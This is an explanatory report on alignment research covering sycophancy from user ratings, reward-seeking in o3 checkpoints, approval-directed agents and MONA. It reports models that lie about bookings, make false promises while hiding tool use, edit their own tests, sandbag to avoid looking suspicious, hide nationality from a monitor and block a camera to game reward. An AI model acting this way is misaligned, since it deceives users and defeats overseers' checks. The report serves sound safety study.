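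Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't detect the harm, because models trained with the 2 per cent minority scored the same as the original model. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved test scores but barely reduced the harm in the therapy task. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the model from lying about successful bookings in the booking task, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

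Williams and colleagues used simulated users and instructed them to reward harmful answers. Their experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are. It also identifies a danger that is smaller with paid evaluators, which is that a model can tailor its tricks to the person rating it. A model usually has no information about the paid evaluator who will rate it, so it can only learn tricks that work on evaluators in general. Users, however, reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, and a chatbot with memory can store that information.

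### What Claude's users approved of

*Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, examined 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read and classified the conversations. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of their classifications were within one level of a human's, a loose standard on a four-level scale.

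The researchers call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic growth first when they care more about wildlife, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position. In the first case the person lacks a relevant fact, and in the second they have lost the unmanipulated state of mind that endorsement requires.

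A transcript rarely shows someone's deeper values, so the researchers mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could plausibly have one of these effects. Severe potential was rare.

The researchers studied approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings in two groups of these conversations with the sample average. The second group contains conversations with signs that the user had adopted a false belief, taken on a value judgment or acted on the advice. The rates of severe potential are from Anthropic's summary of the study.

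| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Approval where there was moderate or severe potential | Approval where distortion seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

These rates depend heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of the traffic. Although severe potential to distort beliefs is rare, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with it.

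Claude seldom invented the false beliefs. Most often, it confirmed what the user already suspected, such as that a relative was spying on them. These users typically asked for confirmation and then built on Claude's answer. Others asked what to text a partner and sent Claude's wording unchanged. Anthropic stresses that these users voluntarily gave up their own judgment. Their approval isn't surprising, since they got what they had asked for.

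The below-average ratings for actions in the Claude study are partly a result of how the researchers sorted the conversations. They often identified a distorted action by the user's regret, and someone who writes "it wasn't me" after sending a message that Claude drafted is likely to press thumbs-down as well. The result shows that users who express regret give bad ratings, but not how many users who follow the advice come to regret it. The low ratings resemble the drop in the shopping study, where buyers lowered their ratings after they learned what they had bought, but that study followed the same people from one rating to the next, while the Claude study compares different conversations.

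Transcripts are a poor source for that number because they contain only what users come back to report. Suppose 100 people send a message drafted by Claude and 20 regret it. If ten of those 20 return to complain and five of the other 80 return to say that it went well, the transcripts would miss half of the regrets. But regrets would still make up two thirds of the recorded outcomes, when the true share is one fifth. The researchers also looked only at single conversations, so they would not count a complaint made in a new chat.

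The first row of the table is more worrying, and regret doesn't explain it. People who had adopted a false belief still rated the conversation above average, even though some had acted on that belief and ended relationships or lost money. Most said they still believed it. Waiting for their later ratings wouldn't help a developer find the problem, because these users never discovered the mistake.

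The study does not show whether Claude targets susceptible users, as the model in the simulation did. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis, appeared in about one conversation in 300, and disempowerment potential rose with vulnerability. This could be because Claude treats vulnerable people differently, or because they ask for more validation and instructions. To tell which, researchers would have to give the model the same request from users with different traits, as Williams and colleagues did.

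Moderate or severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, and the researchers couldn't say why. Users may have changed, or grown more comfortable discussing personal problems. They may also have had fewer ordinary failures to report as models improved, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the ratings.

Validation may do harm even when no false fact is involved. *Who's in Charge?* cites a 2025 study of real conflicts between people, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which found that talking to a sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair the relationship.

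### Endorsement in company specifications

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish descriptions of how their models should behave, and both now aim for more than immediate approval. Under *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026), it is acceptable for people to rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection." Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can supply it. If the person has said they want to improve their programming, Claude should take that into account.

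This use of endorsement is fairly narrow. Elsewhere the constitution asks Claude to weigh what the person wants right now, the goal behind the request, their long-term well-being and their right to make their own decisions. It also warns that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests while harming them in the long term.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which the company describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage closer to this report's definition of endorsement. According to the passage, a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people need it most. A model should also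 consider how the user might respond to relevant information, consequences they have overlooked, or a chance to think more deliberately. For example, a user might later regret sending an angry email.

A developer can describe this target and still fail to train a model towards it. In April 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI considered agreement with the Spec when it designed its rewards, but training still produced the flattering model. A written principle is only one of the signals in training, and users' ratings can outweigh it.

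Developers can use the text in at least two ways. They can generate examples of good behaviour from it and train the model to imitate them, or have a person or an AI grade answers against it. Anthropic also explains the reasons behind its principles, because it expects this to make good values more likely to develop during training.

A grader with a written standard can correct some errors in users' ratings. The flattery isn't aimed at the grader, so they have less reason to enjoy it. But they still see only the conversation. If a user asks whether their partner is manipulative and the chatbot confidently says yes, the grader can object that the answer relies on one side of the story, but can't find out what the partner is like. Grading against a written standard replaces the user's approval with someone else's prediction of what the user would endorse, which can be a better guide than a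 thumbs-up but can still be wrong.

The Claude study includes a small test of whether a reward based on broader standards solves the problem. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 prompts, kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering replies, and sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then selected answers with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The reward model was therefore an improvement on raw thumbs ratings, since users seemed to prefer such answers, but it did little to reduce them. The automated grader that classified the answers was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

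Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, and so fail to teach a model what to do in hard cases. This is a serious fault in a training text, because a model that pleases users and one that serves them will often give the same answers in easy cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec and is exploring new training methods, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

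### The risk of paternalism

A company that trains its model to override what people approve of today needs some authority to do so. The company, or the model, can only predict what a user would endorse. A user who wants to send a blunt email may have thought about it for a week. If the assistant softens the message because it predicts regret, the user loses control of their own decision and may have no way to prove the prediction wrong.

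Both companies accept this objection. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism or worse. The model may raise a consideration and help the user reflect, but must not treat a decision it predicts the user will make as one they have already made. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a programmer who wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong. Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug the programmer's way. They also list lecturing, needless warnings and condescension among the faults Claude should avoid.

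*Who's in Charge?* goes further, treating values as something each person has to discover for themselves. On this view, an AI that substitutes its own judgment can disempower people even when it means well. The paper doesn't object to deference itself, since a patient who follows a doctor's advice may be acting entirely in line with their own values.

The objection is strong against an assistant that disobeys people for their own good, but much weaker against a developer who stops rewarding flattery. Users who give a thumbs-up show that they liked an answer, but they aren't asking the developer to flatter them more next month or to flatter anyone else. The developer can therefore leave some of those ratings out of training without restricting users' choices. When OpenAI withdrew the April update, some users may have missed the praise, but the company took no decision away from them.

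Informing people and then leaving the choice to them is a sensible compromise, but it doesn't work in some cases. The Claude study makes an exception for acute crises, where it puts a person's immediate safety ahead of their empowerment. Someone who believes that their family is spying on them may also hear the contrary evidence and reject it. The assistant can then refuse to confirm the belief without trying to take over the person's decisions, though it probably won't get a thumbs-up for doing so.

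It is also hard to tell from outside whether a model is helping someone reflect or steering them. Williams and colleagues let their trained models reason in private before answering, and the models almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. The booking assistant had learned to ask about the weather in New York because its booking tool was broken and a traveller who stayed at home gave it a better rating, but its question seemed to point out a consequence the traveller might have overlooked.

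## A model that follows what it believes its grader wants

A chatbot can learn to flatter people without knowing that ratings exist, because flattering answers score well and training makes them more common. A more capable model can work out that something is scoring its answers, form a belief about what earns a high score, and act on that belief. *Reward-seeking* is a model's tendency to do what it believes its grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. The grader is the overseer that scores the model's work, here usually a program.

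*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example from an unfinished version of OpenAI's o3 model. The prompt asked for an odd number but also contained data about a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about the grader and answered with an even number.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. In one case of reward hacking, a boat in a racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points, although it had no concept of a reward. A reward-seeking model may refuse to cheat on a programming task only because it expects the grader to notice. Its developers then get the behavior they wanted, but they can't tell from the score why the model behaved that way.

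### Cotra's prediction and Turner's objection

Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the SmartVault report, predicted this behaviour in her 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She argued that a capable model trained on human ratings would learn to "play the training game", doing whatever scores best, even if that means misleading the raters. Like the code checker that repeated the engineer's leap-year mistake, such a model keeps its reward when the raters are wrong, but it does so deliberately.

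In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) objected to the general idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. In his account, reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it. Someone who enjoys a pizza with friends becomes more likely to act on thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby". They come to care about reward itself only if they were already thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be.

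Turner applies this to a robot that puts rubbish in a bin. Each time it does so, a person presses a button that gives it a reward. Training strengthens the robot's thoughts about rubbish. When the robot later finds out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because thoughts about the button never led to a reward.

One reply is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that want high reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a game is the only red object, an agent that likes red things does as well as one that likes reward. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that mainly aim for it.

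Turner expected intelligent agents to care about reward to some degree, though not as their main motive. He allowed that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thinking about reward, and he had not yet analysed agents that start out as language models. That gap matters because a language model has usually read about graders, rewards and unit tests before its reinforcement learning begins, so it already has the thoughts that the robot lacked, and training can strengthen them.

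### Two copies with opposite beliefs

When a grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a well-meaning model behave the same way, so we can't distinguish them by their behaviour. A model's written reasoning helps only sometimes. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to draw out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in about 40 per cent of runs but wrote about the grader in about 31 per cent.

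Højmark and colleagues therefore ask whether a model would act differently if it believed something different about its grader. Stating a belief in the prompt works badly because capable models suspect a test. One model decided a stated grader preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership instead. Another sided with users because it thought graders would reward this, so its apparent loyalty to users was reward-seeking.

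They change the belief by further training instead. One of their experiments works like this:

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's code grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary for-loops.
2. A language model expands each preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents describe what each party wants but not how AI models respond, so the model in training has no behaviour to imitate.
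3. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on a set in which the two parties have swapped preferences.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each one uses comprehensions.

Write $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ for the rate of comprehensions when the grader $G$ prefers them and the developer $D$ prefers loops. The measure of reward-seeking is the gap

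$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions 90 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the gap is 70 percentage points in favour of the grader's preference. A model that ignored both the grader's and the developer's preferences would score about zero, and one that followed the developer's would score below zero.

The opposing party is necessary because models generalise from one party's wishes to another's. In early trials, the documents described only one party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a fictional EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model that wants to serve users might copy the grader's taste by assuming that users share it. It can't assume this if the documents describe users who want the opposite.

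To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the test identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had leaned further that way, so the test appears better at detecting changes in a model than at ranking which parties it most tries to please.

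### Results from o3 and from reward hackers

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies, covering three points of coding style and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and EU law.

The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and leadership. If later checkpoints had only learned the documents better, those gaps should have grown too. The increase was clear on short Python problems, but the evidence was mixed on some of the more complex tasks.

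Quotation marks and loops are harmless, so the researchers ran the same test on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
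| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

Swapping the two parties multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and by nearly 70 for the late one. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report.

The late checkpoint nearly always kept its promise when the grader wanted honesty. When the leadership wanted honesty instead, it broke the promise about as often as it had before reading the documents, so the documents did not cause its dishonesty.

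In a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure. It also reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if it promised not to use a tool and kept that promise. It then made the promise, used the tool anyway and didn't tell the user. In its reasoning, it called this "explicit deception". Earlier cases mostly involved functional deception, but a model that plans a false promise is deceiving intentionally.

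Training that teaches reward hacking also increased the gap. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on programming tasks until they learned to edit the tests that checked their work. Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals. On comprehensions in short Python problems, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

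### How much of Turner's objection survives

The two copies in each comparison had the same history of rewards and differed only in the documents they had read, so a fixed habit can't explain why only one of them wrote loops or broke promises. The late checkpoint must have used a belief about its grader to decide what to do, and more training made it rely on such beliefs more. This is evidence against the view that reward produces only habits tied to particular tasks.

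Such a model still fits well with Turner's account of how reward works. If a model sometimes considers what the grader wants, and doing so helps it score well, reward will strengthen that habit. Turner described this route with the example of a person who thinks about how rewarding pizza will be, but he doubted that training would usually take it.

His main claim was also narrower than "models don't care about graders", because it was about reward optimisers, which he defines as agents that reliably prefer getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. The late checkpoint came close to this when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, since it usually kept its promise instead of completing the task. But the documents also made honesty more prominent in general, so the grader may not have been the only reason. The test also can't distinguish a model that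 wants approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to get something else, such as protection from further training, and it didn't give the models a way to raise their score directly.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Suppose a model goes through 10,000 training episodes spread evenly over $k$ kinds of task. Each kind has a trick that works only there, and at first the model thinks about its grader in 1 per cent of episodes. With 10 kinds of task, training can strengthen each trick about 1,000 times and thinking about the grader about 100 times. With 1,000 kinds, each trick gets about 10 chances and thinking about the grader still gets 100. If the starting rate is $p$, the two are level when

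$$p = \frac{1}{k},$$

so a model that thinks about its grader half as often needs twice as many kinds of task for the general strategy to pull ahead.

*Physics of RL* reports a similar trade-off in a toy mathematical model, where enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out rarer. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use such measurements to check whether the toy model's trade-off also appears in real training.

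Developers often add variety to training so that a model learns the intended goal instead of a shortcut, which is a problem if variety favours reward-seeking. However, trying to do what the developers intended also works across many environments, so variety explains why a general motive might replace narrow tricks, but not why that motive would be reward-seeking. A grader's mistakes could favour reward-seeking, because only a reward-seeking model benefits from them. If so, adding a thousand new kinds of task with carelessly written graders may encourage reward-seeking, while adding the same tasks with accurate graders would be much safer.

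### What the results say about released models

The 87 per cent figure comes from an o3 checkpoint without safety training, not the o3 that OpenAI released. Researchers measured it on one task, after giving the model false beliefs. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training also comes from a single run of one model family.

The original gpt-oss-120b, as released, had a 33-point gap, which suggests that it leaned towards the grader before anyone taught it to hack. But a single measurement of the gap is less reliable than a change in it, because the documents about one party may have been more convincing. Kimi K2.5's 2-point gap is even harder to interpret, since OpenAI's grader and leadership may mean little to another company's model.

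In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) independently tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and found no effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. That training may not have made Olmo a reward-seeker, or the documents may not have worked on it. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either thing.

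Newer models show signs of attention to graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports on its Claude models. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs that it was aware of a grader, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. A model can notice a grader without trying to please it, but the second result suggests that noticing had some effect on what the model did.

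Another of these reports describes how Claude Mythos Preview obtained a task's correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was clearly planning for the possibility of being checked, though a single case can't show how often it does this.

### Why a good score stops being evidence

Friedl and colleagues proved that training a model with correct feedback can leave its goal undetermined. A reward-seeker is a particularly troublesome possible result because it behaves well specifically when it expects somebody to judge it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the shorter account of their work, Højmark and colleagues note that a good score on a safety test then no longer distinguishes models with the right aims from models that will behave badly elsewhere.

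Choosing models by their scores can even make matters worse. Suppose one candidate model in five is a reward-seeker. A well-meaning model passes each safety test 95 per cent of the time, because it sometimes misunderstands what the test requires. The reward-seeker studies what testers look for and passes 99 per cent of the time. If a developer keeps only models that pass 50 independent tests, the chance that a surviving model is a reward-seeker is

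$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.99^{50}}{0.2 \times 0.99^{50} + 0.8 \times 0.95^{50}} \approx 0.66.$$

A perfect record has raised the chance from 20 to 66 per cent.

Training against bad behaviour has a similar problem. If developers catch the model breaking promises and penalise it, the model may learn to value promises, or it may learn that this grader checks whether it keeps them. Either way, it would behave the same on the next test. In the o3 experiment, reading that the grader rewarded honesty was enough to make the late checkpoint keep its promise 91 per cent of the time.

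Given that result, a developer might try to persuade a model that every grader rewards what people would endorse, much as Harris, Corra and colleagues used labels to describe a better evaluator than any in training. This could improve the model's behaviour while it believed the claim and expected to be graded. A pure reward-seeker would still have no reason to be honest on a task it thought nobody would check.

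Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers look for reward-seeking by repeating the test throughout training, because a sudden rise in the gap might reveal that a grader has begun to reward something the developers never intended. They haven't yet shown that this works as an early warning. They also doubt that the method will last, since a more capable model might detect that its beliefs were implanted and hide its preference for the grader. A small gap would then be no more reassuring than a good score on any other test.

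## Agents that choose what the overseer would approve on reflection

A reward-seeking model acts on its prediction of the rating it will receive. In December 2014, Christiano proposed an agent called Arthur that instead estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano called this *approval-directed* behaviour, in contrast to goal-directed behaviour, where an agent takes whatever action it expects to lead to the best outcome. If Arthur played chess, he would make the moves Hugh would favour after studying the board, even if Arthur could see better ones.

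With the judgment function $J$ from earlier sections, Arthur chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; J(d(a),\, m^+),$$

where $d(a)$ is what Hugh would know about action $a$ and $m^+$ is his state of mind after long consideration. This gives Hugh the time that hurried evaluators lack, but not necessarily the facts that endorsement also requires.

### Predicted ratings and received ratings

Christiano used two actions, X and Y, to illustrate the difference between Arthur and an agent that maximises its ratings. X could be telling Hugh a joke that puts him in a good mood, and Y could be fixing his printer. Doing X raises all of Hugh's ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates Y 0.1 above X.

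| | Hugh's rating of the joke (X) | Hugh's rating of the repair (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| If Arthur tells the joke | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| If Arthur fixes the printer | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that maximises the ratings it receives would get 0.7 for the joke and 0.6 for the repair, so it would tell the joke. Arthur instead compares the two actions within each row. The repair is 0.1 ahead in both rows, so he fixes the printer. Comparing two answers in RLHF offers a little of the same protection, because a rater who has read both answers judges them in the same mood.

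We can write $r(a \mid b)$ for the rating Hugh would give action $a$ if Arthur did $b$. The ratings maximiser picks the action with the highest $r(a \mid a)$. Arthur doesn't yet know what he will do, so he averages over the possibilities. If $p$ is his estimate of the chance that he will do X, he picks the action with the highest value of

$$p\, r(a \mid X) + (1-p)\, r(a \mid Y).$$

A reader asked Christiano what would happen if one of the actions changed Hugh's values. Suppose Arthur can either do nothing or show Hugh an argument that would convert him to alien values. The ordinary Hugh rates doing nothing 0.9 and showing the argument 0.1, while the converted Hugh would rate them 0 and 1. A ratings maximiser shows the argument, because it would then get a rating of 1 instead of 0.9. For Arthur, the expected ratings are $0.9 - 0.9p$ for doing nothing and $0.1 + 0.9p$ for showing the argument,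 where $p$ is now the chance that he will show it. He therefore shows it only if he already thinks that chance is more than 44 per cent.

Christiano conceded that an agent's expectation that it would behave badly could be self-fulfilling in this way. As one remedy, he suggested counting only the rating Hugh would give if Arthur had not taken the action, which sets $p$ to zero. He also suggested offering Arthur only actions too small to contain a whole plan for taking control.

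### What Christiano hoped to gain

Someone who gives an AI a goal has to judge entire futures in advance, and Christiano thought this would take an extraordinarily intelligent overseer. An overseer who approves individual actions has to judge only the next one. People could therefore start with a simple agent and an ordinary overseer and improve both together, as long as each overseer could recognise a better replacement.

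An approval-directed agent should also be easier to correct. An AI with the wrong goal might resist having it changed, because the change would make that goal harder to achieve. If Hugh would approve of repairing a flaw in Arthur's design, Arthur repairs it.

Christiano also expected an overseer's mistakes to do less damage. He imagined a Hugh so apathetic that he rated actions only superficially. Arthur would then work half-heartedly, and Hugh would soon notice, whereas a goal-directed agent might vigorously pursue a distorted version of what Hugh wanted. This argument is convincing for general carelessness but not for a blind spot. If Hugh would reliably approve of a repainted wall with the old pipe behind it, as the plumber's client would, Arthur would leave the pipe there.

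Arthur acts only when a plan looks good both to him and to Hugh, so his decisions can be only as good as those of the less able of the two. They also depend on how Hugh uses his rating scale. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur risks his passengers' lives to save a few minutes. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a fatal crossing 0, Arthur takes the detour.

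### Actions that Hugh doesn't understand

Christiano admitted that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he didn't understand them, and that an agent searching for high ratings might find those actions. The SmartVault's search found its camera tricks in the same way. Christiano proposed making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too. Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would approve of that calculation, even if another one would find a higher-rated action. Hugh would presumably reject a search for plans whose flaws he would miss, so Arthur would never run one.

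One reader objected that this doesn't remove Hugh's errors, because he can misjudge a calculation as well as an action, and calculations are usually harder to follow. A reply in the same discussion was that Hugh should be more intelligent than whatever process proposes the options. That seems right, since a wider search is more likely to find an option that Hugh overrates, as in the bug-fixing example. But then the proposal is safest when the agent is weak, and it needs a way to make overseers more capable as agents improve.

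Approval can't guide every step, because Arthur has to do some computation to work out what Hugh would approve of. At the lowest level, he follows the instructions in his program. Christiano's largest concern was whether many small steps that Hugh approves of would reliably add up to behaviour that Hugh approves of.

A developer would also have to produce an Arthur. Wherever an agent can't influence Hugh, Arthur and a ratings maximiser may behave identically, so Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result applies, and Hugh's ratings can't guarantee that training produces Arthur. Christiano at first doubted that selecting agents by their behaviour could produce approval-directed ones. He later decided that it probably could, but considered how to do it a research priority.

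### Judging a plan before it changes the judge

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, compares Christiano's idea with an older one in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). An AI that maximises a scoring program's output can do so by editing the program, which is known as *wireheading*. The older idea is to have the AI judge every plan with its current program. A plan to edit the program then gets a low score, because it achieves nothing that the current program measures.

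Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. In the hard problem, the score depends on what a person thinks, and the AI can raise it by manipulating the person. An approval-directed agent judges its plans by what the person would think of them now. Hugh would be delighted with Arthur after being brainwashed by him, but he would reject the plan now, as long as he recognised it as brainwashing.

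In March 2026 Steven Byrnes argued that people already choose this way when they act out of pride. He had always doubted the algorithms Christiano hoped to use to build approval-directed agents, but he wanted to save the idea itself. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise and is sure he could win it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, and the plan becomes unattractive, even though the real Hugh would be impressed if it worked.

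Alex can hide the trick from the real Hugh, but the imagined Hugh judges the plan as Alex understands it. This gives him an advantage over every human overseer in the earlier sections. An overseer of this kind inside an AI could in principle use everything the AI knew, including facts that no camera or log would show.

Byrnes's example is good evidence that a capable mind can have such a motive. It doesn't show that the motive usually determines behavior, and Byrnes accepts that other considerations may outweigh it. He offers no plan for building it into an AI. He also thinks two problems that Demski had raised remain unsolved.

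One is that the AI would need a learned stand-in for Hugh, who couldn't review every plan himself, and the stand-in may be wrong. A person who considered one plan a second for 16 hours a day would consider about 21 million in a year. Hugh would need 400 years without a break to spend ten minutes on each. Alex already relies on a stand-in, since his pride depends on what he believes Hugh values, and he could be mistaken about that.

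Demski shows how such a mistake could survive training. Suppose people label examples of bridge-building for an AI that has a good model of the world. The AI might learn what a bridge is, or it might learn the rule "whatever people labelled as bridge-building in these examples", which fits the labels at least as well. He suggests also asking people about imaginary worlds, including some where nobody is labelling anything. A bridge in such a world is still a bridge, but the second rule would reject it. People could answer these questions only if somebody explained the AI's imaginary worlds in terms they understood, which is the translation problem from the SmartVault.

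The other problem is that the overseer's knowledge limits the agent. An AI that invents new kinds of technology will consider plans full of concepts Hugh has never encountered. A faithful stand-in for Hugh would have no opinion about those plans, and an AI that could pursue only plans Hugh understood might lose out to one without that restriction.

### A tested relative

The training method in *MONA* is the closest thing to an approval-directed agent that researchers have tested. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind name Christiano's 2014 proposal as a similar idea. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action if it leads to a high total reward over the whole task. MONA trains each action $a$, taken in state $s$, only on

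$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only by taking steps whose usefulness the overseer can foresee.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. Suppose that thorough tests and trivial ones both earn 1 point, and that the program then earns 0.6 on thorough tests and 1 on trivial ones. Ordinary training bases the reward for the test-writing step on the total, which is 1.6 for thorough tests and 2 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA counts only the 1 point for the tests themselves when it trains that step, so it favours neither. In the experiment, the model with ordinary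 training learned to write tests that all had the same answer. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and raised doubts about an English teacher with the same figures. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never caught this. The model trained with MONA decided about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

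In the last experiment, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push both boxes in and earn the reward twice. MONA prevented this even though the overseer never detected the trick. When the researchers let the agent optimise over more future steps, it became more likely to cheat.

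The MONA paper proves that an agent trained with its method has no incentive to influence future rewards, but the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer overrate its current action. MONA can't stop a chatbot from winning approval with a flattering answer, because this takes only a single step. The method works best when developers can divide a task into steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

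The protection also depends on how the overseer forms its approval. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used the result as the approval for each summary. The agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries, because the fixed model picked up on the tone. The researchers therefore want overseers to judge whether a step seems useful without seeing its results. This conflicts with the hindsight feedback that improved the shopping assistant, but that feedback would also reward any hidden trick that produced good results. Hindsight feedback suits advice whose results a person can check, but it is riskier when the agent can tamper with those results.

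Using MONA also means giving up good strategies that people can't understand. The researchers' example is AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who rated moves by foresight would probably have rejected it. In January 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited. They intended MONA for future agents that people couldn't reliably evaluate.

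The researchers calculated approval on the grid from a known good policy, which real developers wouldn't have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced this calculation with simple models trained on examples to predict good behaviour and cheating.

| Training on the grid | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
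| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original project's published data. The agent with learned approval never cheated, but it also rarely did anything useful, so it had little opportunity to cheat. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of the new results come from single runs. With more training, it might have learned the task or learned to cheat. The comparison therefore does not resolve Byrnes's worry about learned stand-ins.

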